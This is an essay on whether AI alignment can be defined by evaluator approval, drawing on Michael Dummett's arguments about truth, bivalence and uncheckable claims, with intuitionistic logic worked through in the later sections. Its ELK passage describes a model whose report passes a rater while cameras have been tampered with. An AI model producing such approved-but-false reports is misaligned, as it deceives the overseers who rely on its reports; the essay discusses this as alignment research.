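# Truth beyond verification and the definition of AI alignment by approval

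## What is alignment by approval, and which claims could no one ever check?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, or in ways that serve people's interests. Researchers also call a system, or a single output of a system, aligned or misaligned. That use needs a standard, and human judgement is an obvious candidate. In approval-defined alignment, a family of definitions, an output is aligned if and only if a specified evaluator approves it or would approve it. The evaluator may be one person, a panel of paid raters, or an imagined person with better information than anyone has. An output's alignment status is whether it is aligned or misaligned under whichever definition is in use.

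Claims that nobody could check are a problem for definitions of alignment by approval. The British philosopher Michael Dummett (1925–2011) held that a claim can be true only if people could recognise it as true, and that we therefore cannot assume every uncheckable claim is either true or false. No published work appears to apply his argument by name to a definition of alignment, so any link this report draws between the two is an extrapolation.

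### Actual approval, idealised approval and truth

Actual approval is a judgement that an evaluator has in fact given, such as a rater's click on the better of two answers. Much of today's training starts from judgements of this sort. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main system to score well with the reward model. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes reward models, preference data and written principles as proxies that may fail to capture what people want. If actual approval defined alignment, this criticism would make no sense for the recorded choices, because they would be the standard itself. The definition also leaves most outputs without a verdict, because raters see only a small share of what a deployed system writes.

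Idealised approval is the judgement an evaluator would give with more time, information, help or reflection. The best-known model of it is the "approval-directed" agent, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in the 2010s. The agent, Arthur, estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh need not rate anything. In one version, Arthur predicts the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

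Christiano proposed this as a way to build an agent and acknowledged its limits. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits how well Arthur can do. In chess, for example, Arthur would do better to play good moves than moves Hugh believes are good. Turning the design into a definition of alignment requires adding that an output is aligned if Hugh would approve it. It also requires a cut-off for approval, since a rating of 0.6 is neither a yes nor a no.

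About a year later, Christiano reworded the proposal so that the agent picks the action the operator would consider best "upon reflection". He noted that a formal version would have to define both the operator and the reflection. How much reflection is needed depends on what is being judged. He thought that to judge a whole future, people might have to learn more than humanity yet knows and become radically different and wiser, but to judge one action, the overseer only needs to know what the AI knows. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence. If the overseer thinks for at least as long as the AI and has at least as much evidence, an AI that predicts the overseer's opinion does as well as one that predicts where the diamond is.

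This is a good argument about what to reward, but approval can still differ from fact, because the overseer and the AI can have all the same evidence and both favour the empty box.

A rival definition does not depend on an evaluator. It says that an output that makes a claim is aligned only if the claim is true. Truth is necessary but not sufficient, since a true sentence can still be cruel or help a burglar, and the condition does not apply to a poem or a request for more information. *Truthful AI* (2021), a study of how to develop and govern AI that does not lie, proposes a weaker standard, that a system avoid "asserting negligent falsehoods". Under the definition by truth, a false claim is misaligned however careful the system was. *Truthful AI* also distinguishes truthfulness from alignment, partly because a simple, tool-like system can be truthful.

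### A diamond and a father

Two examples will test these definitions. The first comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, and goes back to its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report information it holds. Cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a machine-learning system predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* addresses how to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in place from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to stay. Suppose the AI also reports, "The diamond is still in the vault."

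In the second example, a family asks an AI about their father, who died before any surgeon could offer him an operation. The AI tells them that he "would have refused the operation". He never talked about surgery, and nothing else he said or did bears on the choice.

Dummett used a similar case, which Weisberger (1989) quotes in the errata to *Haack on Dummett*. The question is whether Jones, who died without ever facing danger, was brave. One disputant suggests that he was if he would have acted bravely in danger. The other accepts this but denies that it guarantees an answer. We might know any number of facts of the kind people normally count as grounds for such a statement, and still have no ground for saying either that he would have acted bravely or that he would not.

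### Four ways for a fact to be hidden

Off-camera facts are facts hidden from the present rater but not from the AI. For example, a thief has looped the video feed, and the AI's predictions take the loop into account, but the rater sees a diamond and approves the report. The ARC passage that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* reproduces describes such facts, which a model "knows" and which would change our evaluation if we learned them. Actual approval goes wrong here, but idealised approval does not, because a rater who learned of the loop would reject the report.

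Machine-only facts are hidden from all humans but not from the AI. Suppose that nobody can open the vault, and that the only sign of the theft is a pattern across many thousands of sensor readings that no person could interpret, even with all the readings in front of them. More time would not help the rater. Idealised approval matches the truth only if some form of help can convey the AI's information to a human. Christiano treated it as a key question whether AI assistants could do this for everything that AI systems "understand".

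Lost facts are hidden from everyone now, but an observer in the right place could have witnessed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) asks whether Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock. No one can find out now, but a friend at the bedside would have known. The vault becomes such a case if a fire destroys the diamond, the recordings and the AI. *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, a teaching guide to Dummett's 1969 article, imagines a bomb falling on Oxford that December and destroying every trace of whether Dummett had been in his college room. An idealised evaluator can get these cases right only if the idealisation places her where no one was. That is a generous idealisation, but it is clear what she would have had to do.

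The father's choice is different. No one offered him the operation, so he never accepted or refused it, and even someone who watched his whole life would have seen nothing relevant. If there is a fact about his choice, no possible observer could detect it. Philosophers call such a truth verification-transcendent, meaning that it could be true even though no one could ever recognise that it is.

A sceptic may reply that a complete record of the father's brain would have shown what he would choose. If so, his case is like Socrates' sneeze, and the example needs a father whose brain, as far as any observer could tell, also left the choice open. It is uncertain how many real people are like that. But the example requires only that some claims could be uncheckable in this way, and that an AI can produce such a sentence as easily as any other.

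The usual research on hidden knowledge doesn't cover the case of the father. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the aim as getting models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. The vault case meets both conditions, but in the case of the father, the AI has no better information to reveal.

### Bivalence and realism

Computer scientists also call alignment undecidable or unverifiable, but they mean that no general algorithm can check it, not that some outputs are neither aligned nor unaligned. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) assumes a judge function that rules, for any input and output, whether the output is aligned. It then argues that no program could establish, for every possible AI model, whether all its outputs would pass. The argument relies on the halting problem, the proof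 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) likewise treats each behaviour as either meeting its condition or violating it, and counts a system as unaligned after a single violation.

That assumption rests on bivalence, the principle that every meaningful statement is determinately either true or false. The standard example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have found no proof or counterexample and know of no method guaranteed to produce one or the other, but anyone who accepts bivalence holds that the conjecture is either true or false. Bivalence is a thesis about truth. It is usually accepted together with the law of excluded middle, a logical law that lets one assert any sentence of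 the form "P or not P" without further evidence. Formal definitions of alignment tend to assume a two-way split. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), an alignment verifier gives every sequence a 1 or a 0, and a system's behaviour counts as δ-aligned if a sequence drawn at random gets a 1 with probability 1 − δ. If some sequences got neither number, that probability would be undefined until someone decided how to count them.

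A semantic realist about a class of statements holds that they are true or false whether or not anyone could find out which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism*, she thinks that understanding a sentence consists in knowing its truth condition, the circumstance that has to obtain for it to be true, and she allows that this circumstance might obtain even if we could not recognise it. The semantic anti-realist limits truth to what people could in principle recognise. A person might be an anti-realist about arithmetic and a realist about the past, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains. Realism is not quite the same as bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. One could think that some truths are beyond all evidence and still doubt that every sentence has a truth value. Wright (1981), in *Dummett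 and Revisionism*, observed that Dummett often writes as though accepting bivalence were the same as realism, and complained that this leaves unexplained why a realist should accept it.

The father's case shows why the difference matters. Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, defended bivalence by arguing that "he would have refused" can be false without "he would have agreed" being true. "It is not the case that he would have refused" denies the whole conditional, whereas "he would have agreed" denies only its second half. Williamson sided here with the philosopher David Lewis, for whom, roughly, "he would have refused" is true only if the father refuses in all the situations most like the actual one in which someone makes the offer. If he refuses in some of them and agrees in others, both sentences are false, so each still has a truth value, as bivalence requires.

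On that account, the AI's sentence could be plainly false. But the family could not establish that it was, because a character trait that never showed itself might have been decisive, and no observation could rule out such a trait.

### Where the definitions come apart

A defender of approval cannot answer the father's case by improving the evaluator, because there is no further evidence to give her. That reply does work for the looped camera, the unreadable sensors and the sneeze, where we could tell her about the loop, give her an assistant that can explain the readings, or put her at the bedside. Each improvement brings her verdict closer to the facts, so those cases alone make it natural to think of idealised approval and truth as two descriptions of one standard.

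Suppose the family finds the AI's sentence comforting and approves it. If the family is the specified evaluator, their actual approval makes the sentence aligned, whatever is true of the father. Under the definition by truth, alignment depends on the facts about the father. A realist who accepts bivalence will hold that the sentence either passes or fails, though no one could ever learn which. Someone who gives up bivalence for such sentences may not assume that it does one or the other.

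Idealised approval is the hardest to apply. An evaluator with all the time and help she could use might withhold approval because the AI had no grounds, or she might approve anyway because the sentence is kind. There may also be no fact about what she would do. "She would approve it" is about what a nonexistent person would say in circumstances that never arise, so it has the same form as "he would have refused". If the sentence about the father can lack a truth value, the sentence that determines whether it is aligned might lack one too. The parallel is only partial, since people leave a great deal of evidence about how careful judges judge, and the father left none about this operation.

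Is the alignment status of a claim like the one about the father unsettled, or is it settled but impossible to discover? And if we can't use approval to judge such a claim correctly, must the definition use truth instead?

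## Why did Michael Dummett hold that truth cannot outrun what people could recognise?

Dummett thought that we should approach questions about hidden truths by first asking what our sentences mean. He argued that sentences get their meaning from how people use them, and that nothing in this use could give a sentence a truth condition that might be met without anyone being able to tell. He developed the argument over three decades in "Truth" (1959), "Realism" (a 1963 talk first published in 1978), "What Is a Theory of Meaning? (II)" (1976) and, at greatest length, *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991).

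### Meaning before metaphysics

Philosophers have long disputed whether numbers, minds, the past or the physical world exist independently of what we know about them. Dummett thought that these disputes had reached a similar stalemate because no observation could settle them. For example, an unwatched pot boils just as if it had been absorbing heat all along, but idealists, who think that physical things depend on our experience of them, accept this too. He also thought that neither side could say clearly what it was claiming. Each side offered a picture, such as a past that is somehow still there, but could not explain what accepting that picture amounted to.

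Ludwig Wittgenstein, from whom Dummett took the idea that meaning is use, thought disputes like the one between realists and idealists were empty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his story of a realist and an idealist bringing up their children. The children learn to talk about physical objects in the same way, except that one learns to say that these objects exist unperceived and the other to deny it. Wittgenstein suggested that the difference was only one of "battle-cry". Dummett agreed that a real disagreement must make some difference to how people use language, and he found such a difference in mathematics.

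The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer and his followers, the intuitionists, held that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it. Since nobody can promise a proof or a disproof of every statement, they did not assume that every statement is true or false, and they gave up some ordinary forms of reasoning. Suppose a mathematician derives a theorem from the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, and also from its negation. Most mathematicians would accept the theorem, but an intuitionist would wait until someone had proved or refuted the hypothesis. Dummett argued that the two sides must disagree about what kind of meaning mathematical statements have, and not merely about taste, because whether a conclusion follows depends on what the premises and the conclusion mean. He proposed to find out which account of meaning was correct and use it to settle the metaphysics,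 a strategy he called working from the bottom up.

Gaifman (1996), in *Is the "Bottom-Up" Approach from the Theory of Meaning to Metaphysics Possible?*, answers no, though he values the analyses Dummett produced along the way. Gardiner (1994), in *Dummett and Putnam*, a doctoral thesis defending realism, accepts that one can state the dispute in terms of truth but denies that considerations about language could settle it. Even if these critics are right, a sound argument about meaning would still limit what we can mean when we call a claim true.

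### From use to truth

In outline, Dummett's argument has six steps.

1. A sentence has its meaning solely because of how people use it.
2. To understand a sentence is to know its meaning. A speaker must therefore be able to learn the meaning from other people's use of the sentence, and to show in her own use that she knows it.
3. Suppose, with the semantic realist, that understanding a sentence consists in knowing its truth condition, and that this condition might obtain although no one could ever recognise that it did.
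4. For an undecidable claim, no one could learn such a condition from other people's use, and nothing a speaker did could show that she knew it.
5. Understanding an undecidable claim must therefore consist in something else, such as knowing what would count as grounds for asserting it.
6. Truth, for these claims, cannot then go beyond what people could recognise, and we lose our reason for assuming that each of them is either true or false.

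An undecidable claim is one for which we have no method guaranteed to show whether it is true or false. In 1976 Dummett traced such claims to three features of language: talk of what would have happened, as in the father's case; reference to places and times we cannot reach; and generalisations over collections we cannot survey, such as Goldbach's conjecture about all even numbers. He thought such claims were meaningful, unlike the logical positivists, who required that a meaningful statement be one that people could verify or falsify. *The challenge for realism*, a chapter of the book *Michael Dummett* (2002), starts from the premise that we do understand undecidable sentences. Dummett wanted to know what that understanding consists in.

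Dummett held that sentences mean what they do "in virtue of the way we use them, and of nothing else". A speaker's conviction that she means something more does not show that she does, because she can use a sentence well and still misdescribe what she learned when she learned to use it. Dummett compared speakers to soldiers who know enough to play their own part in a battle but have no idea what is happening on a larger scale.

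Dummett's acquisition argument concerns how we learn what sentences mean. A child learns "it is raining" in the rain, from people who can also see the rain. Later she learns to accept other grounds, such as a wet street or a friend's report. She learns "he would have refused" from people who say it because a man refused something similar last year, or because he always said that he would. Every lesson involves something that she and her teachers can recognise. No teacher could show her a case in which the man would have refused but nothing indicated it, so it is hard to see how she could have learned the idea of such a case.

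The realist may answer that she knows what it is for a sentence to be true where people can check it, and extends that understanding to cases where they cannot. She might imagine an observer with greater powers, who could check every even number or look directly into a man's character. Dummett considered this answer in 1976 and thought it raised the same problem again. It explains how such an observer would know whether the sentence was true, but not how we, who lack those powers, know what he would be looking for. Slade's thesis *Anti-Realism* (1982), which defends Dummett's main conclusion, also rejects the appeal to analogy.

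Slade and Gardiner take opposite sides on realism, but both think the acquisition argument depends on the manifestation argument, which concerns how a speaker shows her understanding. This seems right, because if a speaker could show that she grasped a hidden truth condition, she must have acquired that grasp somehow. Psychologists could investigate how, and a puzzle about how she learned it would not prove that she lacked it.

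Dummett held that a speaker's knowledge of her language must at some point be an ability that others can see her exercise. She can sometimes show what she knows by putting it into other words, such as by explaining that a widow is a woman whose husband has died. But this cannot account for all her knowledge, since she needs a language to give the explanation. Dummett wanted to describe everything a child learns in learning her first language, so he could not begin by crediting the child with notions that only someone who already spoke a language could have.

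For a decidable sentence, the ability is easy to describe. Someone who understands "There is a diamond in the drawer" can open the drawer, look, and assert or deny the sentence accordingly. For an undecidable sentence, there is no procedure she could follow to a verdict. *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"* lists what she can still do: agree when she has evidence for the sentence, disagree when she has evidence against it, and profess ignorance when she has neither. Each of these is a response to evidence or to its absence. Suppose one speaker thinks of the father's choice as a fact beyond all evidence, and another knows only what would count as evidence about it. They will give the same answers in every situation. Dummett concluded that crediting the first speaker with extra knowledge does not help explain how she uses the sentence.

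### Jones

In *Truth*, Dummett approached the same conclusion by asking what the point is of calling statements true. P. F. Strawson had argued that "The present King of France is bald" is neither true nor false, because France has no king. Dummett replied that anyone who explains truth must do more than sort statements into classes. They must also say that people who make statements aim at truth, just as anyone who explains chess must say that the players try to win. On this view, as Ask Philosopher's short sketch *Michael Dummett's 'Truth'* (2017) explains, a statement about a king who doesn't exist fails to achieve that aim, so it is false. This rules out one supposed kind of truth-value gap, where a statement is neither true nor false. The case of Jones, who died without ever facing danger, is harder.

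Suppose someone insists that Jones must either have been brave or not have been brave, even though there are no grounds for either answer. Dummett asked what could then make it true that he was brave. Grounds would include facts nobody has collected, such as Jones having been calm under anaesthetic or having stood up to a bully at work, so the case must lack those too.

A realist could appeal instead to an inner state that lay behind everything Jones did and that danger would have revealed. Dummett thought that we picture character this way, as a kind of hidden mechanism, and that this picture makes it seem that Jones must have been either brave or not brave. He objected that we learned to call people brave on the basis of what they do. If an entirely different sort of fact, to which we have no access, could make the statement "Jones was brave" true, the statement would no longer have the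 meaning we gave it.

A realist can still say it is simply true that Jones would have acted bravely in danger, and that nothing makes it true. Dummett held that if a statement is true, something must make it true. This principle is plausible for Jones. If two men had lived exactly alike and never met danger, it would be odd to say that one would have been brave and the other would not, with no other difference between them. But the principle is a separate premise, and it does not follow from anything about how people learn or display the meaning of a sentence.

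Dummett concluded from the example only that we have no right to assume that Jones must have been either brave or not brave. He did not conclude that Jones was neither. Realists and anti-realists will both call a woman brave if she has just run into a burning house, and they disagree only about people who have never been tested.

### One subject at a time

Dummett treated each area of language as a separate case, and in 1991 he listed several. A realist about mathematics thinks mathematical propositions describe a reality independent of our proofs. A realist about the mind thinks a person's behaviour is evidence of her inner states, whereas a behaviourist thinks that to ascribe such a state is just to describe a pattern of behaviour. Scientific realists think physics uncovers what the world is like, while instrumentalists regard its unobservable entities as useful fictions for predicting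 observations. Dummett noted that quantum mechanics lends some empirical support to the opponents of realism here, because a realist reading of the theory seems to lead to intolerable contradictions. In ethics, a subjectivist treats "cruel" much as most people treat "boring", as a word whose application depends on our reactions.

Dummett used the word "anti-realism" because it is colourless, marking the rejection of realism in some area but leaving open what should replace it. The past troubled him most. All the effects of an event can disappear, so a realist about the past must accept that many truths are now unknowable. An anti-realist avoids this by holding that present memories and traces are what make statements about the past true, a view Dummett called deeply repugnant to common sense.

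But the argument from use isn't tied to any one subject. If it works, it would seem to work wherever people make undecidable claims, so Dummett had to ask where to stop. In his last official lecture at Oxford in 1992, which the reading guide quotes, he thought it incredible that the argument could fail in every context, and almost as unlikely that one could push it "to the bitter end" in all of them. He had set out a way of arguing, and whether it succeeds for a given class of statements depends on how people check and use them.

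### What else might a speaker show?

The most natural objection is that we do not learn sentences one at a time. We understand sentences we have never seen before because we know their words and how the words combine. The family learned "refuse" from watching people refuse things, and "would have" from cases where someone could check, as when a person says that a glass would have broken and drops another one like it. They combine these to understand the sentence about their father. On this account, they do not need to show separately that they grasp a hidden truth condition, because they have shown elsewhere that they understand every part of the sentence.

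Wright (1979), in *Strawson on antirealism*, draws the distinction a reply needs, between a general description of what a competent speaker knows and an account of what knowing a particular sentence's truth condition consists in and what would distinctively show it. He thought the second is hardest to give for sentences that we know in advance no investigation could settle, however persuasive its results. Dummett could also accept everything the objector says about words and how they combine. Intuitionists explain complex mathematical statements by their parts too, but in terms of what each part contributes to the conditions for a *proof*. So we could build meanings out of parts whether those meanings are truth conditions or conditions for justified assertion.

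John McDowell attacked Dummett's idea of what it is to show understanding. He argued in 1981 that Dummett had left himself only two options. Either meaning lies behind a speaker's behaviour, where others can only guess at it, or it consists in behaviour that an outsider could describe without mentioning meaning. McDowell thought both were wrong, because people who share a language hear what a speaker says and don't infer it from noises. If a daughter says that her father would have refused the operation, she has shown other speakers of her language that she understands the sentence, and they can say that she understands it to mean he would have refused.

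He also pointed out that we can observe a circumstance on some occasions and not on others. We sometimes see that a person is in pain and sometimes cannot tell. Having recognised the circumstance when we could observe it, we know what it is for it to obtain when we can't. This is a good answer for pain, and perhaps for past events that someone witnessed. It works less well in the father's case. We have watched people refuse operations, but no one has ever observed that a man who was never offered an operation would have refused it. At best people have had evidence for such a claim, and Dummett's account required only evidence.

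Dummett answered that "she understands that he would have refused" uses the notion that a theory of meaning should explain. McDowell denied that this notion can be explained from outside language. If he was right, it is unreasonable to demand that understanding be displayed in neutral terms, and much of the manifestation argument fails. If philosophers do owe such an explanation, McDowell hasn't given one.

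Sanford Shieh reads Dummett's argument as resting on connections between the concepts of meaning, assertion and justification, whereas many readers have taken it to depend on behaviourism or on a worry about how hearers could ever find out what speakers mean. Shieh argues that we have no clear conception of two people who attach different meanings to a sentence yet agree completely about what would justify asserting it. Suppose two of the father's children agree about every possible piece of evidence, but one insists that by "he would have refused" she means a fact beyond any evidence. It is then difficult to say how her meaning differs from her brother's, even if we describe everything they say and do in ordinary, meaningful terms. Because this version of the argument allows such descriptions, it escapes the charge of behaviourism.

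A realist might say that the difference lies in how they reason. The daughter argues, "Either he would have refused or he would not, and in both cases we should have asked him sooner", and her brother will not accept the first half without grounds. This is a difference in use, since they now disagree about what justifies some assertions, but it shows only that the daughter follows a rule of inference. Dummett, unlike Wittgenstein, held that philosophers could find fault with an established practice. He required, for instance, that the grounds on which we assert a statement be in harmony with the consequences we draw from it. So the daughter's rule needs a justification, and if she says that there must be a fact about what her father would have chosen, she is assuming what she has to show.

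### Could anyone identify an undecidable claim?

Gardiner accepted most of what Dummett required of a theory of meaning but argued that Dummett's conclusion still did not follow. The manifestation argument depends entirely on there being undecidable sentences, and Gardiner maintained that no anti-realist could present one without contradicting himself. His reasoning can be reconstructed as follows. If truth cannot go beyond what people could recognise, then anyone who knows that no one could ever recognise "Jones was brave" as true knows that it is not true. Anyone who knows that no one could recognise its negation as true likewise knows that the negation is not true. An anti-realist who presents the sentence as undecidable therefore rejects both "Jones was brave" and "Jones was not brave".

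In mathematics, the anti-realist can reply with a distinction that Wright had set out in 1981. The anti-realist need only say that we cannot *guarantee* a proof or refutation of a sentence, not that none is possible. We cannot guarantee one for Goldbach's conjecture, for example, but someone may still find one tomorrow. An intuitionist will not infer "possibly no one can settle it" from "we cannot guarantee that anyone can settle it".

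Jones is different, because Dummett described the case so as to exclude evidence either way. Wright noticed that if we extend the intuitionists' account of "not" to ordinary statements, this description entitles us to say that Jones was not brave. For intuitionists, proving "not P" means showing that P cannot be proved. The equivalent rule for ordinary statements would let us assert "not P" when we are justified in claiming that no investigation, however thorough, could justify asserting P. By the same rule we could say that Jones was not a coward, and that it is neither the case that the father would have refused nor the case that he would have agreed.

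Wright did not recommend this rule. A mathematical proof is permanent, but later evidence can overturn our grounds for an ordinary claim, so the intuitionists' account of negation may not carry over to ordinary claims. Without the rule, though, the anti-realist still has to explain what "not" means in claims like these. This is awkward for Dummett, because his most vivid example is harder for him to describe than his mathematical ones.

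Gardiner also argued that the anti-realist is no better off than the realist. If understanding a sentence means knowing the conditions that would verify it, and an undecidable sentence has no such conditions, then the anti-realist can't explain how we understand it either. This objection is weaker. Dummett's account requires a speaker to know what grounds for a sentence would be like, and she can know this even when no grounds exist. The family knows that a letter from their father to his sister, or a remark he made to his doctor, would count as evidence about him, though they have neither.

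### The link between tenses

Realists about the past have their own explanation of how anyone could learn the idea of an undetectable truth, based on how the tenses fit together. If someone truly says in 1969 "Dummett is in his room", then someone who says in 1970 "Dummett was in his room a year ago" also speaks truly. Philosophers call this a truth-value link. Everyone who learns to use tenses learns such links, and this one holds even if no evidence survives into 1970. A child who has mastered them therefore seems to have learned how a statement can be true when nothing is left to show it.

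The reading guide explains that in his 1969 article, Dummett imagined two opponents of this realist. One is an anti-realist about everything. He accepts that evidence can disappear, but says that anyone who correctly claims it has disappeared must have some evidence for the claim. A man who remembers burning a document, for example, still has his memory. On this view, nobody can ever correctly assert that something happened and that nothing at all indicates that it did.

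The other opponent is a realist about the present only. He counts a statement about the past as true if it holds in every history consistent with what we now know. The guide illustrates this with the two princes who died in the Tower of London. If the evidence leaves only Richard III and Henry, Earl of Richmond, as possible culprits, then Richard killed the princes in some of these histories and Henry killed them in others. It is then true that one of the two men killed them, but it is not true that Richard did, and it is not true that Henry did. On this view, an event that left no trace can be at most a possibility.

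These replies show that an anti-realist can use the tenses without contradicting himself. It is still implausible that Richard's guilt depends on which documents survive, and Dummett later changed his own account of the past. The realist has a strong case here because someone could have seen the deed when it happened, in or around 1483. The realist can't use truth-value links to make the same case about the father. No one ever offered him the operation, so "He would have refused" is not the later counterpart of a present-tense "he is refusing" that was once true.

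### From truth to bivalence

Even if the argument shows that truth cannot outrun recognition, Dummett still needs the step from there to giving up bivalence. Wright separated four claims that he found bundled together in Dummett's descriptions of realism:

- every statement is true or false, including those that we have no sure way of deciding;
- a statement may be true although no one could recognise that it is;
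- to understand any statement is to know what makes it true, and to know that it is false in all other circumstances;
- whenever a statement is true, there is something in virtue of which it is true.

Wright took the possibility of unrecognisable truth to be the central doctrine, because Dummett's arguments are aimed most directly at it, and he argued that neither it nor bivalence implies the other. Someone who accepts bivalence for Goldbach's conjecture must admit that we cannot guarantee that truth always coincides with what we can decide, but she need not admit that there could be a mathematical truth no one could ever recognise. Conversely, someone may believe in truths beyond all evidence and reject bivalence because some words are vague. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, although everyone understands when it is true to call someone bald.

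If the manifestation argument succeeds, it removes one reason for accepting bivalence but does not rule out others. Wright thought that an anti-realist might even keep all of classical logic.

He also stressed that declining to assert a principle is not the same as denying it. His example was the prediction that people will some day travel at nearly the speed of light. Nothing we now know justifies the prediction, nothing rules out that someone will justify it later, and no method is sure to settle the matter. On Dummett's account we may not then assert that the statement is true or that its negation is. But we are also not entitled to say that the statement is neither true nor false. Likewise, his argument as a whole does not identify any statements that lack truth values.

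Wright's deepest doubt was about the first step, that meaning comes from use. Dummett needed a sentence's meaning to determine which new uses of it are correct. Otherwise he could not criticise people for reasoning in ways unfaithful to what their sentences mean. Wright imagined people who can count but have never learned to add, and who through some misunderstanding adopt the rule that 17 and 29 make 45. One of them counts 17 hazelnuts and 29 walnuts and concludes, without counting them all together, that he has 45 nuts. We are sure that a careful count would give 46. If it does, he can say that somebody miscounted or slipped in an extra nut, just as we would say there was a mistake if it gave 45. Neither side can refute the other by observation, because an unnoticed mistake is always possible.

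We want to say that he is simply wrong, and we can prove that 17 and 29 make 46. But if we say that the proof shows what he meant by his number words all along, we assume that their meaning had already fixed the correct answer, whether or not anyone ever acknowledged it. Wright thought it far from obvious that anyone could explain how meaning does this without appealing to facts that no one could recognise, which Dummett rejected. If Dummett dropped the assumption, he would have trouble saying that realists misuse their own language.

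### A challenge to explain

These difficulties make it hard to regard the argument as a refutation of realism. It depends on the assumption that speakers must be able to show their understanding in terms that do not presuppose it, and McDowell gave a serious reason for doubting this. It also relies on a notion of correct use that may need the objectivity it puts in question. Still, anyone who says that a claim may be true beyond all possible evidence should be able to explain what grasping that possibility consists in, and how it differs from knowing what would count as evidence. Realists can partly explain this for pain and for the past, where somebody is or was in a position to tell, but they have much less to offer for Jones and the father.

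Dummett was writing about human speakers, so applying his challenge to machines is an extrapolation. But a developer who wants an AI system to track truth, and not merely what evaluators would accept, faces a similar challenge. In the diamond case, she can make progress by looping the camera footage herself, opening some of the vaults afterwards, and rewarding the system for reports that turn out to be correct. If it then gives correct reports about vaults it was not trained on, she has observable grounds for saying that it tracks the diamond and not the picture on the screen.

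The developer cannot do this for the father. No training example comes with the right answer, because nobody has ever been able to recognise one. Suppose one system responds to what the father would really have chosen and another responds only to what the evidence supports. If they disagreed about him, nobody could mark either answer right or wrong. The developer can still tell the system to say what is true about the father, but unless she can explain what that requires beyond following the evidence, she has not said what she is trying to teach it.

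## If bivalence fails, is an uncheckable claim neither true nor false?

Someone who accepts Dummett's challenge may want to say that the sentence about the father is neither true nor false. People often summarise Dummett this way. The sketch on Ask a Philosopher presents the question of Jones's bravery as one of the harder "truth value gaps". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intuitionist thinks that Goldbach's conjecture may, for all we know, have neither a proof nor a counterexample, in which case nothing would give it a truth value.

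In "Truth", Dummett maintained that no statement is neither true nor false, a principle known as *tertium non datur* ("no third is given"). Wallace gives one of Dummett's reasons in *Unshadowed Anti-Realism*. We need no special convention to decide when a statement is false, because it is false if it fails to be true. There is then no point in dividing statements that fail to be true into those that are false and those that are neither.

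Dummett gave up bivalence because we have no guarantee that it holds. In mathematics, we have no guarantee that every sentence has a proof or a disproof, as Peter Pagin explains in *Intuitionistic logic and antirealism* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998).

Dummett refused to say that Goldbach's conjecture is true or false, and he also refused to say that it is neither. Intuitionistic logic shows that this position is consistent, and that someone who reasons as the intuitionists do would contradict herself by saying "neither".

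### Proofs of "or" and "not"

In classical logic, truth tables give the meanings of the small logical words. "P or Q" is true if at least one of P and Q is true, and "not P" is true if P is false. Intuitionists explain the same words by saying what would prove a sentence that contains them:

- A proof of "P or Q" is a proof of P or a proof of Q, or a method that is sure to produce one or the other.
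- A proof of "if P then Q" is a method for turning any proof of P into a proof of Q.
- A proof of "not P" is a method for turning any proof of P into a proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

Intuitionists believe their mathematics is consistent, so they think no one will ever prove 0 = 1. As Wright observes, a proof of "not P" therefore amounts to a construction that rules out any proof of P.

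With these meanings, some sentences of the form "P or not P" are easy to prove. Take "100 is the sum of two primes, or it is not". We can check every pair of smaller numbers, and we soon find 3 and 97. The same holds for an even number with a million digits, because we know the search would end with an answer, even though it may take longer than a lifetime. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and a search through all of them would never end. We have no proof, no disproof and no method sure to yield either, so an intuitionist does not assert "Goldbach's conjecture is true or it is not", though she does not deny it either.

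### Why "neither" leads to a contradiction

If she went further and claimed that this sentence was wrong, she would contradict herself, whatever claim P stands for, as the following proof shows.

1. Suppose that not (P or not P).
2. Suppose also that P.
3. From line 2 it follows that P or not P, because a proof of one side is a proof of the whole.
4. Line 3 contradicts line 1.
5. So, given line 1, supposing P leads to a contradiction. That is what "not P" means, so we may drop the supposition in line 2 and conclude not P.
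6. From line 5 it follows that P or not P, this time because we have the other side.
7. Line 6 contradicts line 1.
8. So line 1 itself leads to a contradiction, and we may conclude: not not (P or not P).

The proof never assumes that P is either true or false, and it drops both of its suppositions by the end, so the conclusion depends on neither. The conclusion therefore holds for Goldbach's conjecture and every other mathematical claim, even those we have no hope of settling.

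For an intuitionist, saying that P is neither true nor false is equivalent to line 1. Wright points out that an intuitionist can accept two ordinary assumptions about truth: that "P is true" and "P" are interchangeable, and that P is false just in case "not P" is true. Under these assumptions, "P is not true" is equivalent to "not P", and "P is not false" is equivalent to "not not P". So anyone who says that P is neither true nor false is asserting both "not P" and its negation. A philosopher who believes in truth-value gaps must reject one of the two assumptions, for example by holding that "P is not true" is a weaker claim than "not P".

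A classical logician would remove the two "nots" in line 8 and conclude "P or not P". An intuitionist can't, because she would need a proof of P or a disproof of it, and this proof contains neither. It gives only a method for defeating any claimed refutation of "P or not P", and she doesn't count showing that a sentence can't be refuted as proving it.

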